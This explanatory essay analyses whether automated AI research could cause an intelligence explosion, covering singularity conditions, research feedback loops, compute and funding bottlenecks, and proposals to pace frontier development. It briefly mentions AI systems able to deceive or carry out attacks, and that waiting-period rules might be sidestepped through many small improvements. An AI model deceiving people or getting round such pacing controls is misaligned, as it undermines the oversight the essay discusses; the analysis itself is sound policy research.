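Ord's main example is a process in which progress is proportional to *A* × log *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to log *A*, which rises by the same amount each time *A* doubles. Suppose *A* starts at 2 and takes a year to reach 4. It then reaches 16 after two years, 256 after three, about 65,000 after four and 4.3 billion after five. The growth rate doubles every year, but *A* remains finite at every date.

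The two cases differ in how quickly the doublings shorten. With a fixed power, each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment, so the total time is finite. With *A* log *A*, the doubling times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which has no finite sum. Ord's general test is to add up the time that every further small gain would take, and the process has a singularity if the total is finite.

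A process without a singularity can stay ahead of one with a singularity for years. The process in the first row of the earlier table reaches infinity after about 93 months, by which time the *A* log *A* process has doubled about 210 times. The *A* log *A* process is ahead from the end of the first year until a fraction of a second before the other reaches infinity.

Ord suggests how real research might follow this pattern. If each of *A* AI researchers learns a little from the others, and so contributes in proportion to log *A*, their combined progress is proportional to *A* log *A*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same form because it avoids infinity. But Ord concedes that this is a narrow case, since duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily slow growth further.

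The *A* log *A* case also shows a limit on what a laboratory could learn by measuring its own progress. In the example, when *A* is about 65,000, a 1% rise in efficiency raises progress by about 1.09%. A researcher who measured that response would correctly conclude that the loop was strong enough to speed up, but could not tell whether it led to a singularity, because a process with a singularity could produce the same measurement. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion.

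λ and β might also change as the software improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two steps that each account for half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, training would still cost half as much as before, so overall efficiency could only double. A spurt could also end because one part is already close to its limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. An *r* above 1 today therefore doesn't mean that *r* will stay above 1.

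### Efficiency is not intelligence

In these equations, doubling *A* means having twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that there is still no model of an actual *intelligence* explosion. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would probably have little effect on the world.

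Eth and Davidson count a new ability as one doubling of software if it raises the research output of AI systems as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition keeps the equation simple, but it doesn't help anyone measure such gains in advance. They admit that the unit is unclear until AI can do all the research.

Models that leave out intelligence can be too cautious or too optimistic, depending on how much of the research AI can already do. Ord regards the efficiency model as roughly a lower bound once AI can do all of it, because AI researchers could then work on intelligence whenever that helped more. Before then, extra copies can't do the tasks that still need a human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this earlier stage with two returns, one from running more AI work on the same chips and the other from reducing the share of tasks that only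 humans can do. Growth speeds up in the long run only if both are above 1. If the first were 1.5 and the second 0.8, the loop would fade, even though someone who studied only efficiency would predict an explosion.

A model of intelligence would also need a scale, and the choice of scale affects what counts as acceleration, as it does with chess ratings. *From AGI to ASI* considers the possibility that AI gains equal steps in capability only when effective compute grows exponentially. Each doubling of efficiency, *A*, would then add one step, so exponential growth in efficiency would bring only linear growth in capability. The *A* log *A* process, which is super-exponential in efficiency, would be exponential in capability, reaching 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps in successive years.

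This change of scale doesn't affect whether or when a singularity occurs. If *A* becomes infinite on some date, so does the number of times it has doubled. Ord shows that the same is true of any two measures that can only go to infinity together. The choice between a measure and its logarithm still affects whether growth counts as super-exponential.

In other pairs of measures, one goes to infinity while the other stays finite. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes on 4% of tasks, and the rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per mistake rises from 25 to 33, then 50, then 100, and becomes infinite in the fourth year. That measure has a singularity, even though the share of tasks the system gets right has risen at a steady pace from 96% to 100%.

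Ord applies this to the "time horizon", a widely used measure of AI progress published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the longest tasks that AI systems can do reliably, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. But it could still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas, and a later system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

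Efficiency may have the same weakness. Much recent progress came from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord suggests that in fields without a clear way to score an answer, performance might level off no matter how much effective compute a system had. If so, even infinite efficiency would not make AI better than people at everything.

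## In what order would the phases of an explosion follow?

In Jones's equation, better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI system that finds a better way to train models can't benefit from it until a new model has been trained. This delay limits how sharply progress can accelerate, and it helps explain why an explosion might pass through several phases instead of following a single curve.

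### How short can the loop get?

Training delays are a large part of the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, generation time is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.

Ord models an explosion as a series of turns, each of which takes some time and adds something to capability. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

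- The times of all the turns add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the turns add up without bound.

If the times have no finite total, only finitely many turns fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling no matter how many turns there are. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many turns fit before a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

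Solomonoff's thought experiment meets both conditions, because speed keeps doubling and the ever-shorter doublings take four years in total. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would take as long as in the original version, but each later one would take longer.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time needed in Solomonoff's version | Time needed with a one-month minimum |
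|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6 | 64 times | 47.25 months | 47.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 47.95 months | 51.5 months |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 47.99995 months | 61.5 months |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 48 months | never |

With the minimum, speed keeps doubling every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. That is extraordinarily fast, but it is steady exponential growth.

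Larger gains per turn can't produce a singularity if the turns don't shorten fast enough. In one of Ord's examples, the turns take a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, and each turn multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with more than 600 digits. This process has no singularity, because the total time grows without limit. In a second example, the turns shorten very slightly faster, and each adds less capability than the one before (1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on). This process does have a singularity, but if the first turn took a year, it would arrive only after about a century. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it would be in practice.

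In equations without delays, growth that speeds up forever without reaching infinity in finite time is a narrow special case, such as the *A* log *A* process. Ord's result implies that such growth is the normal form of acceleration once each turn of the self-improvement loop takes some minimum time.

Doubling times can hide this difference. If a new AI system appears every month and is first twice, then four times, then 16 times as capable as its predecessor, the doubling time falls from a month to two weeks to one week. The doubling time can keep falling towards zero while the generation time stays at one month, but a constant generation time rules out a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two longest stages of training.

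### Ord's four phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can keep shrinking towards zero. The loops in AI research vary widely in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, improving how a large model learns from its training data takes months, and rewriting the code around a finished model can take seconds. But the shortest loops improve only a small part of the system. A model that keeps rewriting the code around itself will probably run out of useful changes unless the model improves too.

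If the generation time has a minimum, and each generation improves capability by the same percentage, four phases follow.

| Phase | Growth of AI capability | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human speed | Exponential, at the pace of human research | AI does enough of the research to shorten the loop |
| 2. Climb | Super-exponential | The generation time reaches its minimum |
| 3. Machine speed | Exponential again, but much faster | Capability approaches a ceiling |
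| 4. Saturation | Slows and levels off | Nothing further in the model |

Suppose each new AI system is twice as capable as the last, and automation cuts the time needed to develop one from a year to a month. Capability doubles every year in the first phase, at shrinking intervals in the second, and every month in the third. The third phase might be brief, because faster growth reaches the ceiling sooner. At one doubling a month, AI would become a million times as capable in about 20 months.

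A steady fast phase occurs only if the self-improvement loop reaches its minimum length before capability nears its ceiling. Otherwise, growth goes directly from acceleration to saturation.

Steady exponential growth in the third phase also requires each generation to bring the same percentage gain, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't support with data. If each generation added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly once generations stopped getting shorter. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even at the minimum generation time. When generations have a fixed length, the idea-production equation gives a constant percentage gain only if λ and β are exactly equal. The growth rate in the third phase is therefore more likely to rise or fall than to stay constant.

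The explosion could still be harmful. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of AI progress every year.

### Three loops with different delays

Ord's sequence describes a single loop, but AI could improve itself through several. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three loops, which differ in how long each cycle takes.

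In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the methods for getting more out of a finished model. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months by one estimate. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips). Factories then have to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of new chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years.

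Software would probably come first, because it has the shortest delay and is easier to automate. The work is entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own researchers and generate the data they need to automate the job. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and because testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, it could complete several rounds of software improvements before the first improved chips arrived.

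The three researchers give rough odds that each loop would accelerate once AI fully automated it. The odds cover only what is technically possible and leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance that it accelerates together with the earlier loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | about 65% | about 75% |
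| Chip production | Years | about 80% | about 90% |

The software loop would probably start first, but it is also the most likely to fade. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) base each loop's odds on its returns to research, *r*, which must be above 1 for the loop to speed up. They put *r* for software at around 1 or slightly higher.

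Their estimate for chip technology starts much higher. In the past, each doubling of the resources for chip research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI would supply only the thinking, which they assume is 60% of those resources, so they reduce the figure to three. They then double it to six, because more computing power also allows developers to train more capable models, and cut it to four because the easiest ideas will already have been found. Some experts think that today's chip technology is close to its limits, which lowers the figure further, though they think it would still be well above 1. Their odds of only 65% suggest that they don't much trust these adjustments.

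The case for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots raises output further.

The combined odds are higher because the values of *r* add up. If software and chip technology each had an *r* of 0.7, neither could keep accelerating alone, but together they would have an *r* of 1.4. The loops also share some weaknesses. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to help research only a little, all three weaken at once. This makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than if the loops were independent.

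Since the loops start at different times, an explosion needn't follow Ord's phases just once. Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** software and chip technology aren't enough to accelerate progress. All three loops together begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up over time, until AI progress doubles in months or less.
- **Bumpy:** software improves rapidly but slows after gains of about 1,000-fold. The chip loops start slowly and later become extremely fast.
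- **Rapid:** software improves at least a million-fold within months. The resulting AI systems shorten the delays in chip research and production so much that progress never noticeably slows.

In the bumpy scenario, AI progress would speed up, level off and then speed up again, perhaps years later. An observer who saw the software loop fade could wrongly conclude that the explosion was over. In the gradual scenario, AI would become much more capable than people only after a long industrial expansion, a possibility strategists have given little attention.

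These delays also give some idea of how fast Ord's third phase could be. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Developers can make and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. Once those improvements run out, the time needed to train a new model would limit the pace, unless better software or chips shortened that time too.

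### Simulating the software loop

Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how far the software loop could go by itself in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the point when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

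The simulation has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when full automation begins | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, *r*, counting only labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

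Each run draws a value for every input and then calculates the length of each software doubling in turn. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled in usefulness every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. The length of each later doubling depends on *r*, which falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

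With the middle values, acceleration is weak and doesn't last. The second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. When software has covered a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and the ceiling, *r* has fallen to 1, and progress slows after that.

Across all the runs, Davidson and Houlden obtained these odds:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
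|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year odds to 60% and 20%. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, and another three between that and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They conclude that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before, averaged over a year, and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast unless someone finds a radically different way to build AI.

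The one-year odds depend mainly on the size of the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. With the stock of chips fixed, software must therefore advance at six times its old pace to deliver three years of progress in one, and at 20 times its old pace to deliver ten. If the pace never changed after the initial speed-up, their assumed range would give a sixfold speed-up or more in 60% of cases and a 20-fold speed-up or more in 17%. These figures are almost the same as the simulation's 57% and 18%.

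The one-year odds therefore depend mainly on the guess about the initial speed-up, because later acceleration in some runs roughly balances later slowdowns in others. Acceleration affects the four-month odds more. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be 21% instead of 41%, and the chance of ten years of progress would be zero.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Five AI researchers given the same description of full automation made estimates that correspond to a typical tenfold speed-up of software progress. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the figure was 28-fold. A formula that gives labour and computing power equal importance yields a 15-fold speed-up, with most of the gain coming from faster thinking rather than from more researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure, eightfold, as their middle value,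 partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

The middle value of *r* also depends on a series of judgements, much like Eth and Davidson's. These judgements raise the image recognition estimate from 1.4 to about 4 and then lower it to 1.2.

In one of two variations that Davidson and Houlden tried, AI progress requires training new models from scratch, and training has to take half as long each time the pace of progress doubles. Some software gains therefore go into shortening training instead of increasing capability. The one-year odds hardly changed, at 57% and 19%. But this variation lets training time keep halving for as long as progress speeds up, so it doesn't test what would happen if the loop reached a minimum length, as Ord expects.

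In the other variation, AI gradually takes over the research over five years while the supply of chips grows. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rises to 32%, although Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to the more favourable values they used for *r* and the distance to the ceiling.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader objected that the forecast is far more elaborate than the evidence supports. For instance, Davidson and Houlden guess that better learning algorithms than the brain's could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the upper figure isn't 300, or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. They also worried that formal methods would make guesses look like measurements, especially to people who read only the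 headline result.

Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles, and that a precise model lets critics put in their own numbers. But he accepted that the distance to the ceiling is much more uncertain than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as a study of exactly how big the explosion would be.

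The criticism of the ceiling is correct, but it matters most for the extreme runs. Davidson notes that *r* might fall below 1 early on even if the ceiling is distant. Ten years of progress would make software about 10 billion times as efficient, a far larger gain than machine learning has achieved so far. The initial speed-up is the more serious problem for the one-year odds, because much of the evidence for it consists of guesses by those five researchers.

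Davidson and Houlden acknowledge most of this. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", warn against trusting the exact numbers, and list errors in both directions. Holding the supply of chips fixed probably makes the forecast too cautious. But the simulation may overstate the explosion because weaker AI systems will have used up easy improvements before it begins. It also assumes that a given increase in effective compute will keep raising capability as much as in the past, which may not hold if developers have to spend heavily on producing new training data.

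### Coding first, then research judgement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the software loop by skill. The project is the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its model has three stages:

1. AI takes over all of an AI company's programming. The group calls a system that can do this an "automated coder".
2. AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick useful experiments and learn from the results. At that point it can do all the research.
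3. AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The order matters because programming and research taste have different bottlenecks. Faster programming lets a company run experiments sooner, but eventually the company runs short of chips. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so it remains useful when chips are scarce. In the fastest simulated explosions, taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. If taste improves more slowly than that, the explosion can fade until the company gets more computing power.

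The AI Futures model describes how AI would speed up research more concretely than Davidson and Houlden do, since they treat all software progress as one quantity. It also allows the supply of chips to grow. But research taste is hard to measure, and many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, trusts the model's predictions about the speed of an explosion less than its predictions about when coding will be fully automated.

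His colleague Eli Lifland used the model to estimate how long it would take to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting there in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. He raised the three-year figure much more, which fits the long delays in those loops.

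These odds aren't directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's. Lifland's period starts earlier, while people still guide much of the research, and ends when AI reaches a certain level of ability rather than after a fixed amount of progress.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures model for using 33 adjustable settings, compared with eight in METR's model. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether AI's time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways to forecast that date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods now give similar dates, but their agreement is little evidence of how fast progress would be afterwards.

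In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project also began simulating the training of each leading AI model, which made the forecast explosion somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. A footnote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the forecasting model had previously left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, a large part of the generation time. One of the forecasters suspects that the forecasting model still omits other unavoidable delays. To allow for them, he gave a 25% chance that going from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task would take at least six months, however fast the rest of the model ran.

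## Could shortages or political choices stop an explosion early?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work. But a fixed stock of chips might end an explosion if AI researchers run out of computing power to test their ideas. Shortages of data, time, human judgement or money could also end one, and people could choose to slow AI down.

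### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs labour to come up with ideas and computing power to test them. If a good enough researcher can design one experiment that replaces ten, labour and computing power are substitutes, because more of one makes up for a lack of the other. If every idea needs a large test run, the two are complements, and extra researchers soon end up waiting for chips.

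The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where research lies between these cases. If σ is 2, a company whose wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing power will use about 2% more computing power per employee. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows total research effort when the number of chips stays fixed, labour multiplies and both inputs have equal weight.

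| Research labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 1.9998 |

In the last column, no number of AI researchers can quite double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, *r*, must exceed 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, AI labour counts only in proportion to its share of research effort, so with a share of one third, *r* would have to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, growth keeps speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If that were so, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

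They estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Comparing the two changes gives a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion with a fixed supply of chips look possible.

Whitfill and Wu's second calculation gives the opposite answer. As leading models get larger, a realistic test of a new idea needs more computing power, so they measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of a leading model. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing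 without extra experiments.

Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This means that in the second calculation, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power on experiments that year, and only 10% on final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, σ would be unchanged, but nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio changed over time. The first result depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

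A common reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of a leading model gives a reliable answer, a laboratory can do a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size run. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving of this kind doesn't affect whether growth keeps speeding up. Small runs would affect that only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from them. Eth and Davidson think a way round the shortage is plausible, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need in the past. However, the same algorithms make leading models more capable. If useful experiments have to keep up with those models, a laboratory can still run only as many as before.

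### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

The algorithms may also depend on a growing supply of chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that new methods made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which methods were responsible. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and including published estimates for other methods raised the total to less than 100-fold.

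Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the scale of notable models in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to about 350-fold. Correcting the balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. Together, the two changes produce a gain of about 1,300-fold, which is 88% of the reconstructed total of 3,360-fold on a logarithmic scale.

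This means that a developer whose supply of chips stopped growing might also find that its algorithms improved more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more chips. If *T* then also rises to 1,000, capability jumps to a million.

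The best reply to the argument that better algorithms depend on a growing supply of chips is that developers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were buying more chips every year and had no reason to look for anything else. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would search for methods suited to that stock, as university laboratories with small budgets do now. Nobody has tested whether such methods would be as powerful as those developed for large scale.

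The evidence that gains from new algorithms depend on scale is also incomplete. The largest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. They also left out the newer methods that train models to reason. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for a similar effect in historical records and found it negligible. If the effect is real, it could sometimes help an explosion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that new algorithms might then add more capability at a fixed computing budget when that budget is large, so an explosion that began later, with more chips in place, could go further before it stalled.

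### Data, retraining and judgement

Better data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that it explains most of this progress. Developers can benefit only once from filtering poor text out of a training set. Data for later stages of training, such as automatically marked practice problems, looks easier to expand, and AI systems could help to produce it. A data shortage is therefore more likely to hold AI back in areas where answers are hard to check than in programming or mathematics.

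Retraining time is a different sort of limit because it restricts how fast AI can improve without using up a resource. Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient algorithms could keep making training runs shorter. But an efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also make the model more capable, as in Davidson and Houlden's variation.

Human judgement could also hold back a largely automated laboratory. Suppose people spend 10% of a project's time choosing questions and deciding which results to trust, and AI makes everything else instantaneous. The project would then go only ten times as fast. AI would also have to take over nine tenths of the judgement to make the project 100 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds in this limit by treating research tasks as complements.

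The share of research that needs human judgement seems to be shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues report a test of decisions about what to do next in AI research, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But they also cite four attempts at fully autonomous research that revealed weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. The need for human judgement now looks more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one permanently, though even a small remaining share would greatly limit the pace of research once everything else was fast.

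### Growth spurts

A self-improvement loop can also stall because AI improves only part of the training process, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Suppose again that training a model takes two steps, whose computing costs add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

*A* is overall efficiency, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. AI can improve only *A*₂. The table starts with *A*₁ at 100 and *A*₂ at 1, so nearly all the cost comes from the step that AI can improve.

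| *A*₂ | Overall efficiency, *A* | Share of cost from the step AI improves | Gain in *A* from the next doubling of *A*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% | 98% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 96% | 93% |
| 16 | 14 | 86% | 76% |
| 64 | 39 | 61% | 44% |
| 256 | 72 | 28% | 16% |
| 1,024 | 91 | 9% | 5% |

At first, each doubling of *A*₂ almost doubles overall efficiency. By the end, AI is still making its own step much more efficient, but this hardly raises overall efficiency, which can never exceed 100.

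The acceleration ends well before the ceiling is near. Suppose a 1% rise in *A*₂ directly speeds up further work on *A*₂ by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in *A* speeds up that work by another 0.7% by making AI more capable. The loop is then strong enough to accelerate at the start, but growth in *A* begins to slow once *A*₂ reaches about 13, when *A* is only about 12. Anyone who measured the loop before that point would have found real, self-sustaining acceleration and could have greatly overestimated how far it would go. Growth could accelerate again if AI learned to improve the other step.

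Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where checking results takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. New network designs are harder, because testing one properly can require a large training run.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model (2026) describes a similar pattern within a single task. AI agents quickly pick the easy improvements, like apples on low branches, and then find little more however long they search. METR saw this when it had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but they kept finding improvements for much longer.

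That is evidence against an explosion driven only by running more copies of the same agent. It is weaker evidence against an explosion in which each generation of agents is more capable and can find improvements that the previous one could not. METR's curve for the agents also comes from a single run.

### Who pays?

AI progress in recent years has needed rapidly growing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and outside investors still pay for most of the spending. Investors were still willing to do so in November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

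Spending on AI research cannot triple every year for long. If it started at 0.1% of world output and tripled every year while output grew 3%, it would exceed world output in about six and a half years. The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem "running out of GDP". It could slow software progress sharply. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, which implies an *r* of 1. If tighter budgets let effort grow only 10% a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall to 10% a year too.

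Automation could loosen this budget limit in two ways. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns, so research effort can grow without a larger budget. More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. If 1% more training compute eventually brought in over 1% more revenue, and spending on chips kept pace with revenue, this loop could accelerate even without better algorithms. But it would be slower than a software loop, because customers have to adopt the new models and companies have to build data centres. Money is therefore a serious obstacle mainly if research can't advance without many more chips.

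### Choosing to slow down

People could also slow AI before any shortage does. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, stresses that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, not immediately. In September, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist warned that AI could advance as much in weeks as it now does in a year. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group conceded that limited computing power, diminishing returns or long training runs might prevent this. They still wanted governments to have ways to pause certain work, because there might be no time to create them once an explosion had begun.

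Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit for the whole industry, with an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He also wanted regulators to be able to block the training or use of models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities.

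Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these measures would achieve. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the explosion, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

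A waiting period has more effect because it lengthens the generation time. If each new model had to wait 90 days before doing research, every turn of the loop that relied on a new model would take at least 90 days. By Ord's result, capability then couldn't reach infinity at a finite date, although it could still grow very quickly. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous.

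### The case for and against pacing

Pacing is worthwhile only if people can use the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because AI was then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Researchers can now study such behaviour in real systems, and he thinks even one or two more years of research could greatly reduce the danger. The economic cost might also be modest at first. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that people could keep using existing models, which have barely begun to change science and business. Semafor's *View* similarly expects years of growth from current AI as companies build more data centres. However, later models might have cured diseases sooner, and this loss grows with a longer delay.

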